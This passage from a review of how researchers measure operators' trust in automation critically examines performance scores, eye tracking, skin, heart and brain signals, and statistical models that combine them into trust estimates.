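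Scores also depended on the kind of engagement. Cadets averaged 71 points when defending and 51 when attacking, a difference Schaefer and colleagues attribute to the timing rules. A crew with more defensive engagements would have scored higher on average without any change in its trust, its skill or the machine.

### Drones in a search-and-rescue task

A third experiment measured trust during the task instead of afterwards. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people used simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The system suggested flight paths, and every three minutes its suggestions switched between good and poor. Poor ones could take a drone out of the search area or through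 smoke. Participants could change their trust rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, at any time.

Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and performance. Participants located 87% of the survivors on average. With eight drones, the average fell from 91% to 83%, but trust did not change significantly. The fall is not surprising, because the same 20 survivors were spread over nearly twice the area.

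This is weak evidence against the proxy in general, because the task met few of the proxy's conditions. Half of the suggestions were designed to be poor. Participants could plan every route themselves, and they checked 81% of the sets of suggestions before responding. Each mission also had only about eight sets, so accepting or rejecting them had little chance to affect the result.

One should expect only a weak correlation between trust and performance. Patton found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence. If dependence correlated with performance at 0.5, and nothing else connected trust to performance, then trust and performance would correlate at 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.08.

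Some experiments find a link between team performance and trust. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants' accuracy when working with an AI correlated at 0.26 with their scores on a scale of how they related to it, which included questions about trust. But the same scores correlated at 0.22 with over-reliance, so participants who scored higher also tended to follow the AI somewhat more often when it was wrong.

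### What a commander learns from the score

Performance measures how well a particular team did a particular task under test conditions, and it can be scored without inferring anyone's state of mind. A commander will often care more about performance than about trust. The soldiers at Fort Carson distrusted their vehicles and still hit most of their targets. Raising their trust would have helped only if the automation could do some of the work better than they could.

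But a single score doesn't show how the team would do if the machine got worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating how well people recover from errors as well as how well they perform. The first two operators in the earlier table show why. Both score 0.84 with a machine that is 90% accurate. Suppose that bad weather or an enemy's deception lowers the machine's accuracy to 50%, and that both go on deferring as often as before:

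first operator: 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.56

second operator: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.68

The gap would shrink if the first operator noticed the problem and stopped deferring. To find out whether she would, the commander needs to test the team with a failing machine.

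## Eye movements and signals from the heart, skin and brain

An operator may lose trust in a machine well before she overrides it or the team's score falls. Researchers hope to detect the change sooner from her eyes and body, without interrupting her work to ask. But a sensor records only something physical, such as where her eyes point or how well her skin conducts electricity. The researcher then picks a feature of the recording, such as the number of glances per minute, and assumes that it rises or falls with trust.

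The table lists the usual signals. The descriptions of the sensors come partly from *Measuring Trust with Psychophysiological Signals*, a 2020 survey of the field.

| Signal | What the sensor records | Typical feature | Value read as less trust | Other things that change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Direction of the eyes | Number or length of looks at the machine | Higher | Workload, complexity of the scene |
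| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupils | Average size, or how much it varies | No agreed direction | Light, mental effort, boredom |
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current passes between two electrodes on the skin | Average level, or brief rises | Higher | Heat, movement, any excitement |
| Heartbeat | Electrical signal of each beat | Heart rate; variation between beats | Faster; less variable | Exertion, stress, breathing |
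| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Strength of a rhythm, or average response to an event | Depends on the feature | Surprise, attention, muscle movement |
| Near-infrared imaging | Light that returns through the scalp | Change in blood oxygen | No agreed direction | Mental effort, blood flow in the scalp |

### Looking at the machine

An eye tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and works out where the person is looking. Software then splits the recording into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. To measure monitoring, the researcher marks out the machine's part of the screen and records how often or how long the operator looks at it. The researcher assumes that people check a machine less if they trust it. In the satellite task, a trusting operator would spend more time looking at the map and less looking at the labels.

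*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016) examined gaze and trust in 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they did another, visually demanding task. Those who reported more trust in the automation tended to check it less often, and those whose trust grew during the session tended to cut down their checking. Hergeth and colleagues conclude that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour.

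Patton's review reports an average correlation of -0.31 between trust and monitoring, based on only three correlations. Two come from the same 35 drivers: -0.25 for their general tendency to trust automation and -0.27 for their trust in the situation at hand. The third, -0.41, comes from six people in Muir and Moray's 1996 experiment. Weighting the three by sample size gives -0.27. For 35 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of -0.27 runs from about -0.55 to 0.07, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent.

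Patton also left out a fourth correlation, of +0.35. It came from a study in which participants could click to see more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and those who trusted the automation more looked at the extra information more. Patton excluded it because clicking and then reading takes more effort than a glance. This is sensible, but including the fourth correlation shrinks the average to about -0.14.

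Later experiments support the link, but only for one kind of trust. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, pooled three experiments for NASA in which automation helped people to monitor a system. People who reported more performance-based trust looked at the monitoring task less, but there was no such link for trust based on process or purpose, the other two parts of Lee and See's scheme. This makes sense because a display can show whether a machine is doing its job but not what its designers intended, so an operator who suspects that the machine serves someone else's interests may see no reason to watch its gauges more closely.

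Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of a signal that was right 70% of the time. Over the sessions, their performance-based trust rose and they looked at the system less. Growing trust may explain why they looked less, but so could practice, boredom or tiredness.

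Gaze depends heavily on how busy the operator is. Patton describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier workload made people look at the automated task less without changing their trust. In a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, a heavier workload reduced both looking and trust, so anyone who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have mistaken the fall in trust for a rise.

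*Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* reports that people looked back at an automated teammate more often when the environment was more complex, and less often when the teammate was more versatile. A rise in such glances could therefore reflect a more difficult mission rather than a change in trust.

Patton treats monitoring as a form of dependence. Like other kinds of checking, monitoring varies with how much time the operator has, so gaze is most informative when researchers compare the same person at moments of similar workload.

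### Pupils, sweat and heartbeats

Eye-tracking cameras can also measure pupil size. Light strongly affects it, but so do mental effort, emotion and attention. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, explain that flashes of light and sudden events change pupil size within seconds, while alertness changes it over minutes. They smoothed their pupil data over about 85 seconds to remove the fast changes. Smoothing does not remove the effect of slow changes in brightness, such as when a simulated vehicle drives from open ground into a forest.

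An experiment with music shows how trust might affect the pupils through surprise. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people listen to ten-second excerpts from songs they had already said they liked or disliked. Before each excerpt, one of three recommendation systems predicted whether the person liked or disliked the song. The systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Participants rated their trust after every tenth excerpt, and they already trusted the more accurate systems more at the first rating.

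When the system had predicted dislike, the pupils responded differently to liked and disliked songs, and the difference ran in opposite directions for the 80% and 20% systems. According to the paper's text, a liked song widened the pupils more than a disliked one with the 80% system, but the figure caption gives the opposite direction, so it is hard to know what to expect in a new experiment. Cheung and colleagues also compared the pupil responses with the systems' accuracy, not with each person's trust ratings. Their result may be a sign of broken expectations. Surprise and trust are probably related, because someone with no expectations of a machine can't be surprised by it, but a person can also be surprised when a machine she distrusts gets something right.

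Skin conductance has a simpler physical basis. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Researchers attach two electrodes, often to the fingers, and measure either the slowly changing level of conductance or the brief rises after particular events. A rise begins a second or more after the event and takes several seconds to fade, so the responses to two alarms in quick succession may merge.

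The assumption is that people who distrust a machine are tense. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, a study of automated driving, participants who reported more trust had lower skin conductance activity, watched the road less and paid more attention to another task. Crowell and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Schaefer and colleagues in which people who gave unreliable robots low trust ratings had high skin conductance. But an unreliable robot can also startle or annoy people, and distrust, surprise or annoyance could each raise skin conductance.

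For the heart, electrodes on the chest pick up a sharp electrical spike at each beat. (Many wristbands use light instead, and detect the pulse of blood under the skin.) Heart rate comes from the average time between beats. Heart rate variability is how much that time changes, and a common way to calculate it is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. Suppose that five beats are 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds apart:

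heart rate = 60,000 / 815 ≈ 74 beats per minute

RMSSD = √((40² + 50² + 40²) / 3) ≈ 44 milliseconds

Stress tends to make the heart beat faster and more regularly, so researchers usually expect distrust to raise heart rate and lower its variability. Stites and colleagues describe a study by Tenhundfeld and colleagues that compared heart measures with questionnaires and behaviour while people rode in a self-driving golf cart. The three kinds of measure agreed very little. In a 2023 study of automated parking, by contrast, people spent longer watching a system they reported trusting less.

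Stites and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that the heart measures covered the 20 seconds after an incident, while the eye tracker followed events as they happened. The second is that there is a clear reason to expect people to look at a machine when they are paying attention to it, whereas the heart responds to many things.

### Responses in the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the voltages that arise when many brain cells are active together. One measure taken from the recording is the strength, or power, of a rhythm such as theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) or alpha (about 8 to 12). Another is the event-related potential, the average voltage at each moment in the second or so after a type of event. Researchers have to average over many events because the response to a single one is small compared with the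 brain's other activity.

Stites and colleagues write that "there is not a 'trust in automation' ERP component", meaning that no known brain response is specific to trust. They and others instead measure how the brain responds to a machine's errors, assuming that trust affects this response.

The usual task is an adaptation of the flanker task, in which a person presses a key to identify the middle symbol in a row while ignoring its neighbours. In a 2018 experiment by de Visser and colleagues, participants did this task and also watched an algorithm do it. The algorithm was right 60% of the time in some blocks and 90% in others. About a fifth of a second or more after an error, the voltage at the front of the head became more positive. This response was larger when the algorithm was 90% accurate and in people who reported more trust. De Visser and colleagues reasoned that errors attract more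 attention when someone trusts the machine. Telling participants that experts rather than novices had built the algorithm made no difference.

Stites and colleagues tried to replicate and extend this with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories. Participants saw an S or an H in white and then the algorithm's answer in yellow. Each watched four blocks of 160 answers and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each block. Across the blocks, the algorithm was right 60% or 90% of the time and was either equally good with both letters or better with one. The researchers told half the participants which letter the algorithm did better with, but this changed neither the brain responses nor the ratings.

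The 90% algorithm got higher trust ratings, as one would expect. The table shows what the brain responses did.

| Response | Time after the algorithm's answer | Larger for errors than for right answers? | Did this difference depend on reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early negative response, front of the head | 125–175 ms | No | No |
| Positive response, front of the head | 200–250 ms | Yes | No |
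| Late positive response, back of the head | 500–700 ms | Yes | Yes, it was larger at 90% |

The positive response at the front of the head was associated with both reliability and trust in 2018, but with neither in this study. The late response depended on reliability, but similar responses occur whenever people see something rare that matters to their task. Errors were rarer with the 90% algorithm, which made 16 in a block, against 64 for the 60% algorithm. Stites and colleagues accept that participants' brains seem to have responded to the errors much as they would to any other surprising event.

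The researchers then correlated the size of each response with the trust ratings in each block. One of the twelve correlations was significant. In the block where the 60% algorithm did better with one letter, people with a larger late response to errors reported less trust (r = -0.486, p = 0.032 after a correction for four tests). With 24 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.74 to -0.10. The published p-values match one-sided tests, and a two-sided test with the same correction would give about 0.064. Correcting for all twelve tests would weaken the result further.

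Even if this correlation is real, it would be difficult to use. The late response was larger for the algorithm that people trusted more, but within one block it was larger in people who trusted the algorithm less. An observer could not tell from a large response alone whether it came from a better machine or a more sceptical person. A large response to errors might mean that someone trusted the machine and was surprised, as de Visser and colleagues proposed, or took the error seriously and lost trust, as Stites and colleagues proposed. Both explanations are plausible, so a researcher could choose whichever one fits after seeing the data.

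The experiment also required little trust in Lee and See's sense. Participants watched the algorithm, could see at once whether it was right, made no decisions with its answers and had nothing to lose. Stites and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and see the responses mainly as a way to study which errors people notice and expect. This seems a better use for them than monitoring operators. Excluding trials with blinks and other disturbances removed about a fifth of the trials on average, which would leave only about 13 errors to average in a 90% block. Collecting those took a whole block of watching letters on a screen, so the method is far from measuring trust at a given moment.

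Brain rhythms can be measured without a precisely timed event, which makes them more practical during a mission. But they too can reflect something other than trust. In the music experiment, participants trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least. While the system's prediction was on the screen, theta power was highest for the 50% system and lowest for the 80% system, though the difference between the 50% and 20% systems was not significant. If theta power rose with distrust, it should have been highest for the 20% system.

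Uncertainty may explain this order better. The 50% system's predictions were useless, whereas the 20% system was untrustworthy but quite predictable, because people could learn to expect the opposite of what it predicted. A model that Cheung and colleagues fitted to the participants' song ratings suggests that they did learn this.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the brain's blood supply instead of its electrical activity. The device shines near-infrared light into the scalp and measures how much returns. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs this light differently from oxygen-poor blood, so researchers can estimate changes in oxygen near the brain's surface. These changes are a sign of brain activity because active areas receive more blood. *Measuring Trust with Psychophysiological Signals* notes that some devices are portable and cost only a few hundred dollars, while a magnetic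 resonance scanner fills much of a room and requires the person to lie flat. But fNIRS locates activity less accurately than a scanner, and it is much slower than EEG because the blood supply takes several seconds to respond. Its link to trust is also indirect. An operator may use more oxygen at the front of the brain because she distrusts a machine's advice and thinks harder about it, or because the case itself is difficult.

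### Seven soldiers and 287 features

Crowell and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory recorded several of these signals together in a more realistic setting. Seven soldiers with 12 to 39 years of experience crewed a simulated group of one armoured vehicle and two robotic ones. They fought 17 scenarios of about an hour each over two weeks. Automation helped them recognise targets, and in some scenarios they had further aids, such as voice control of the map. After each mission they completed six questions about how trustworthy the systems were, the twelve-item checklist, and a questionnaire about trust in their human teammates. The study was exploratory, and the researchers searched about 300 variables for any associated with trust.

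The researchers first looked at heart and breathing measures, adjusting for each soldier's resting level. The table gives the correlations with trust, and an asterisk marks those where p was below 0.05.

| Questionnaire | Average heart rate | Average heart rate variability | Average breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of teammates | 0.04 | 0.22* | -0.21 |
| Six questions about the systems | 0.37* | -0.30* | 0.31* |
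| Twelve-item checklist | -0.02 | -0.23 | 0.53* |

If distrust is stressful, trust should be associated with a slower and more variable heartbeat. Soldiers who reported more trust in their teammates did tend to have more variable heartbeats, but those who reported more trust in the machines tended to have less variable heartbeats and faster breathing. Crowell and colleagues suggest that trust in people and trust in machines may produce different bodily responses. Alternatively, busy missions may have both raised the soldiers' heart rates and given the machines more chances to be useful. The results also depend on the questionnaire, since heart rate was associated with trust on the six questions but not on the checklist.

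The published results contain some mistakes. The text says that heart rate fell as trust in teammates rose, but the reported correlation is slightly positive, at 0.04. The correlations for cooperation among teammates are identical, to three decimal places, to those for teammates' trustworthiness, so one set is probably a copying error.

A more serious problem is that the p-values imply roughly 70 to 80 independent ratings, but all the ratings came from seven people. If one soldier always breathed quickly and always gave machines high ratings, his dozen or so missions would be counted as a dozen pieces of evidence for a link between breathing and trust, when they should count as one. If breathing and ratings differed mainly between soldiers, the effective sample size would be close to seven, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant.

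The researchers then tested 287 features, 267 from EEG, 16 from eye tracking and four from the heart, for correlations with every questionnaire item. With so many comparisons, some correlations will look significant by chance, so they applied a strict correction. After the correction, no feature correlated significantly with trust in teammates, but four of the checklist's twelve items and two of the six questions about the systems each correlated with at least one feature.

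| Item | Features that correlated with it |
|---|---|
| "I can trust the system" | Variation in pupil size (0.60) |
| The system is dependable | Variation in pupil size (0.63); similarity of two EEG channels at the front of the head (-0.67) |
| Wariness of the system | Alpha power at two places towards the back of the head (-0.69 and -0.70); average height of gaze (-0.57) |
| Familiarity with the system | Minimum heart rate (0.61) |
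| Competence of the system | Seven measures of how EEG channels vary together (0.66 to 0.71) |
| Reliability of the system | One of the same seven measures (0.67) |

Only one of the 287 features correlated with the item directly about trust. The only heart feature on the list correlated with familiarity, the checklist item that fits worst with the others. Crowell and colleagues suggest that the pupil result arose because the systems left the soldiers with less to do, citing research in which pupil size fluctuated more when people were bored or tired. If so, the pupil result was a sign of boredom, and an Army that used pupil size to detect healthy trust would sometimes mistake inattention for it.

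These correlations are much larger than most others in the field, partly because of how the researchers selected them. The published statistics for the checklist imply about 50 ratings. With that many, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.57 to remain significant after correction for more than 3,400 tests, and the smallest that did was 0.57. This excluded weaker correlations, and chance will have inflated some of the strong ones. A model that predicted wariness from brain rhythms and gaze separated high and low answers perfectly, but the researchers thought this was probably because it had fitted quirks of a small, unbalanced dataset.

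The study also tested predictions made beforehand about trust between the soldiers. The researchers expected teammates' pupils to widen and narrow together, particularly when two people operated the same vehicle. They did, with an average correlation of 0.25 for pairs sharing a vehicle and 0.14 for other pairs. Pairs whose pupils were more in step also rated the team's cohesion slightly higher (r = 0.23), although the analysis treated 203 pairings of the same seven people as independent. Across the 16 missions with usable data, the corresponding correlation was 0.38 and not significant. Two people in one vehicle may also see similar scenes, so their pupils could move together partly because of the light.

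Crowell and colleagues present this work as a search for candidate measures, and plan studies in which they will deliberately change the level of trust. Those studies are the right next step because trust in this one varied along with the mission, the aids, the crew and the passage of two weeks.

### From the signal back to trust

The most common objection to bodily measures is that they track arousal or stress. Stites and colleagues write that heart rate and its variability may reflect stress or workload more than trust alone. Kohn and colleagues classed heart rate and skin conductance as measures of perceived risk as well as trust, which allows for an operator who trusts a machine completely but is still frightened of the enemy. A study by Hirshfield and colleagues, included in the 2020 survey, is titled "Trust in Human-Computer Interactions as Measured by Frustration, Surprise, and Workload".

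Suppose that distrust usually does make people sweat. It does not follow that someone who is sweating distrusts the machine. Neuroscientists call this mistake reverse inference, and a simple example shows how large the error can be. An operator's trust is low at 10% of moments. A skin response follows 70% of the low-trust moments and 30% of the others. In 1,000 moments, the results would on average be:

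| | Skin response | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Other moments | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The probability that trust is low, given a response, is 70 / 340, or about 21%. If a supervisor's screen showed a warning at every response, about four out of five warnings would be false. Low trust is rare, so even a modest rate of responses at other moments produces most of the responses.

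The skin response is still informative. A response raises the probability of low trust from 10% to 21%, and the absence of one lowers it to 30 / 660, or about 5%. Researchers who use such signals can also reply that they need not interpret a response on its own, because several things can raise the 21% figure.

One way to make a response better evidence of low trust is to control the context. If the experimenter keeps the room cool, the workload steady and loud noises out, fewer responses will have other causes. If this cut the response rate at other moments from 30% to 10%, trust would be low for 70 of 160 responses, or 44%. The researcher could also look only at moments when low trust is likely, such as just after the machine has made an obvious error. If trust is low at 40% of these moments, and the response rates are the original 70% and 30%, low trust accompanies 61% of responses.

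A second signal also helps. If it has the same rates as the skin response, and its false responses occur independently, then trust is low in 38% of the cases where both respond. But independence is hard to achieve. The heart and the sweat glands both respond to fright, for example, so a loud bang may set off both, and a heart signal then adds very little. Gaze would be a better signal to combine with skin conductance because different things disturb it.

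Distrust may also produce more than one physiological pattern. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles*, researchers recorded participants' EEG and eye movements while they experienced a simulated car that drove normally, hesitantly or aggressively. The hesitant and aggressive styles produced distinguishable responses, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that distrust can arise in different ways. These preliminary results suggest that a system designed to detect fear of an aggressive machine could miss impatience with a hesitant one.

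Fixing predictions in advance guards against choosing a signal that works only by chance, though it does not change how often a real signal occurs. A researcher who compares 287 features with twelve questionnaire items makes 3,444 comparisons, and about 172 will pass the usual 5% test even if none of the features is related to trust. In new data, a feature that passed by chance would respond equally often at low-trust and other moments, so a response would leave the probability of low trust at 10%. De Visser and colleagues' finding gave Stites and colleagues an advance prediction of which brain response should go with trust, and the prediction failed.

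Context is harder to control in a real aircraft than in a laboratory. The aeromedical review by Ranes and colleagues drew on ten years of research to rate 57 measures for use in aircraft, including questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals. It recommended 28 for operational use and 23 with caution, and rejected six for lack of evidence. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated whether each measure would suit the setting. A sensor can do well on both ratings and still respond mainly to stress rather than trust. Ranes and her co-authors left bodily measures out of their later study of 17 Army aviators.

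## Models that turn many signals into one trust estimate

Gaze, sweat, heartbeats and brain rhythms all respond to many things besides trust, but those things differ from signal to signal, so a model that combines the signals might separate trust from the rest. To build one, researchers record people's signals while they work, ask them from time to time how much they trust the machine, and fit a formula that predicts the answers from the signals. If the formula still works when the questions stop, it can estimate trust continuously without interrupting people's work.

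### From recordings to a running estimate

Researchers record all the signals on a shared clock. The participants' ratings become the labels, the values that the model has to reproduce. A program cuts the recordings into windows, one before each rating, and reduces each window to features such as average heart rate. Because resting heart rates and brain rhythms differ between people, researchers usually express features relative to a baseline recorded while the person sat still.

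The data often cannot support all the features, so researchers select some. They then fit the model, which gives each selected feature a weight, and test it on data they set aside before selecting features. Among hundreds of candidates, some will match the ratings by chance, and if researchers used the test data to select them, they will match the test ratings too. A model that passes the test can run live, producing a new estimate from the latest window of data about every 30 seconds.

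The simplest kind of model is a linear regression, which gives a number on the rating scale:

estimated trust = b₀ + b₁ × feature 1 + b₂ × feature 2 + …

The computer chooses the weights (the b's) that make the squared differences between estimates and ratings as small as possible. A common variant, LASSO, adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises:

sum of (rating − estimate)² + λ × sum of |weights|

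The penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, so LASSO selects features as well as weighting them. A larger λ leaves fewer features in the model.

A classifier gives a category instead, such as low or high trust. A category is easier to act on, but someone has to choose the cutoff, and *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) calls the split arbitrary. A cutoff of 0.50 puts ratings of 0.49 and 0.51 in different classes but groups 0.51 with 1.00.

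Regressions and classifiers usually treat each window separately. A state-space model also uses its previous estimate, on the assumption that trust seldom jumps. It predicts the next value from the last one and then corrects the prediction using the new signals. Suppose that the last estimate was 0.60, the model expects no change, and the new signals alone point to 0.30. If the model gives the new evidence a weight of 0.25:

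new estimate = 0.60 + 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.525

One odd window therefore has little effect on the estimate, which protects it from noise but also delays its response to real changes. If the operator's trust has fallen to 0.30 and every later window reflects this, the estimate will still be about 0.37 after five windows, or two and a half minutes with a window every 30 seconds.

### Twelve people and 320 predictors

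Rindfuss and colleagues used almost every signal in the field in their satellite study. On each of four days, the 12 participants did six trials with a different version of the system. Each version combined one of two reliability levels with either terse or natural explanations of its confidence. The 2,304 slider ratings served as the labels.

During the trials, the researchers collected heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, near-infrared brain imaging, eye movement and button click data. They also had background information from questionnaires. The table shows how many features they computed from each source and how many LASSO kept when they fitted a model to all the data.

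| Source | Features computed | Features kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared imaging | 360 | 157 | 44% |
| EEG | 125 | 35 | 28% |
| Skin conductance | 63 | 26 | 41% |
| Eyes | 37 | 10 | 27% |
| Heartbeat | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Breathing | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Background | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Clicks and other task records | 16 | 11 | 69% |

LASSO chose from roughly 1,770 candidate features, more than the table shows, because the researchers calculated eight versions of every heart, breathing, skin and eye feature, each adjusted differently for the person's usual level.

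LASSO kept task records that included the time participants spent inspecting labels and the shares of labels they opened, ignored, agreed with and reopened. It also kept background items: age, race, and scores for propensity to trust and for complacency about automation. It dropped the personality scores for extraversion and agreeableness.

Many features in the table overlap, so LASSO can often swap one for another with little change in accuracy. When the researchers repeated the process on different portions of the data, the selected features changed but the accuracy stayed much the same. They also warn that the overlap may make individual weights unreliable. For these reasons, the table is not a reliable ranking of which signals reflect trust.

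To test the approach, they set aside one random trial out of six for every participant and day. They selected features and fitted weights using the other trials, then predicted the 384 ratings they had set aside. They did this ten times with different random trials. The models kept 320 predictors on average, and the average Q² was 0.64 (range 0.55 to 0.69).

Q² measures how well a model predicts data that it was not fitted to. The usual formula is:

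Q² = 1 − [sum of (rating − prediction)²] / [sum of (rating − average rating)²]

A perfect model has a Q² of 1, one that always predicts the average rating has a Q² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative Q². A Q² of 0.64 means that the model's squared errors were 64% smaller in total than if it had always predicted the average.

The improvement looks smaller in units of the slider, which runs from 0 to 1. The model's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, was about 0.13. This and the Q² imply that always guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.21, so the model reduced the error by about 40%.

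The models fit the training data better, with an adjusted R² of 0.83. Some drop on new data is normal, but a drop this large suggests that the models had partly fitted quirks of the training data, as might be expected with 320 predictors and only 240 training trials.

A system estimating trust in real time could not have used all the inputs. The 16 task records included participants' answers after each trial about how much they had relied on the system. Some versions of the bodily features also used the person's average over the whole experiment, which is unknown until the experiment ends.

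### Unseen trials are not unseen people

The model was tested on new trials from the same people whose data had trained it. Each participant had contributed 20 other trials to the training data, including five from the same day with the same version of the system. This matters because people use the slider differently. One participant in the satellite study gave consistently low ratings and another consistently high ones.

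A model can use such differences to predict ratings without detecting any change in trust. With 12 participants, a regression needs only 11 suitable facts about each person to reproduce everyone's average rating exactly, and this model kept 14 background features. If half of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, a model that always predicted each person's own average would have a Q² of about 0.5 without any sensors. A good benchmark for the sensors would be the person's average rating in the day's other trials. A Q² of 0.64 would be much less impressive if that benchmark scored 0.60.

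The model's predictions generally rose and fell with each participant's ratings, so it did more than reproduce averages. But it did worst for the people whose ratings swung most sharply, and a supervisor would most want to know about those swings. Rindfuss and colleagues also acknowledge that predictions got worse when they excluded all of a participant's data from training.

In *Operator-Agnostic and Real-Time Usable Psychophysiological Models of Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Richardson, Buchner and colleagues (2025) had ten people monitor a simulated spacecraft habitat and predicted each person's ratings with a model fitted to the other nine. They used no background information and only methods that could run live. The Q² for trust was 0.58, which suggests that some of the relationship between bodily signals and ratings carries over to new people. However, the sample was small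 and everyone did the same task.

Some studies test their models in ways that are easier than predicting unseen trials. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) had ten students supervise a simulated robot arm that put 90% or 30% of its cubes in the right place. The students could move a slider at any time to report their trust. The researchers fitted a separate model for each student and found that measures of how EEG channels synchronise usually predicted trust better than the strength of brain rhythms did.

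However, they split the time points at random between training and test data, so a test point could have close neighbours in the training data with almost the same trust rating and similar brain activity. A model can do well on such a test by matching neighbours and still fail on data from a new day. The comparison between the two kinds of EEG feature is more useful than the accuracy of either, because both had the same advantage.

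### A model with a memory

Qin and colleagues built a state-space model for the satellite task using only EEG. Their ten participants gave a slider rating every 30 seconds. The strength of six brain rhythms at 62 electrodes gave 372 features per rating, which a small neural network compressed into two numbers. The model treats these two numbers, a, as noisy evidence of a hidden state, x, that changes gradually:

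xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + noise

aₜ = C xₜ + noise

A describes how the state carries over from one moment to the next, and C describes how it shows up in the compressed EEG. Another small network turns the result into a trust estimate. Training fits all these parts jointly so that the compressed numbers help predict both the EEG and the ratings.

Qin and colleagues compared this model with a linear state-space model and a LASSO regression that has no memory. They tested all three on held-out trials from the same ten people.

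| Model | Average correlation with ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, with memory | 0.60 | 0.123 |
| Linear, with memory | 0.49 | 0.128 |
| Linear, without memory | 0.36 | 0.170 |

Most of the reduction in error came from adding memory. The non-linear model had a significantly higher correlation than the linear model with memory, but the difference in their errors was small and not significant (p = 0.297).

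Even the correlation of 0.60 is higher than one should expect in live use, because the researchers smoothed the estimates. The estimate for each moment therefore also used signals from later in the trial, which a live system would not have. The researchers describe the linear model as using a filter, which works without later data, so smoothing may also explain some of the gap between the two models.

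Another possible problem is that each version of the system was used on a different day. The EEG cap never sits in exactly the same place twice, so a model's predictions might reflect small differences in the signals between days, along with the usual trust on each day. Testing the model on whole days excluded from its training would show how much this matters. Rindfuss and colleagues reduced the risk by dividing the EEG in each trial by a resting measurement taken just before the trial.

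### A classifier that gave one answer

Researchers at Southern Methodist University and the training company CAE want real-time trust models for military use, so that a display can adapt when an operator trusts it too little or too much. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking data from the drone experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, in which people rated their trust from 1 to 5 during search-and-rescue missions. Earlier classifiers mostly used EEG, sometimes with skin conductance. Among them, a 2016 model by Hu and colleagues reached 71% accuracy, and a 2022 neural network by Choo and Nam reached 94%. Another, described in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018), drew on data from 48 adults.

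Gibbs and colleagues used data from 22 people, after dropping six whose ratings hardly varied. They split each person's ratings into low and high at that person's median, and turned the 30 seconds of gaze before each rating into a map of where the person had looked. They fitted several classifiers for each person on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

The best model had an accuracy of 0.76. Its recall was 1.00, so it identified every case of low trust, and its precision was 0.76, so 76% of the cases it labelled as low trust were correct. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that gaze can identify trust reliably.

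But these three figures are consistent only if the classifier labelled practically every case as low trust. Of the 1,037 test ratings, about 788 must have been low and 249 high. A rule that labelled every case as low trust, without using any eye data, would therefore be about 76% accurate and have the same recall and precision as the classifier. None of the nine classifiers the researchers tried was more accurate than this rule.

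A median split can divide ratings this unevenly because many ratings on a five-point scale equal the median, and counting them all as low makes low trust the majority. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of low and high cases that the classifier gets right, is a better score for uneven classes. Here it would be (1.00 + 0) / 2, or 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. The researchers also tried a single model for all participants and report that it did not perform well.

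Scielzo and Lin (2025) nevertheless cite the result as a success in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, describing it as a preliminary model that "could accurately classify trust". Scielzo also co-authored the gaze study.

Scielzo and Lin looked for bodily signs of trust in a more realistic setting. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four simulated autonomous aircraft under their command. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each of five suspected enemy positions was real and not a decoy. The researchers varied the system's accuracy, and in some missions they added a second task by turning nearby fishing boats hostile. Participants used the tablet to rate their trust, and it prompted them after 45 seconds without a rating. The ratings averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the system was mostly accurate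 and 2.37 where it was mostly wrong.

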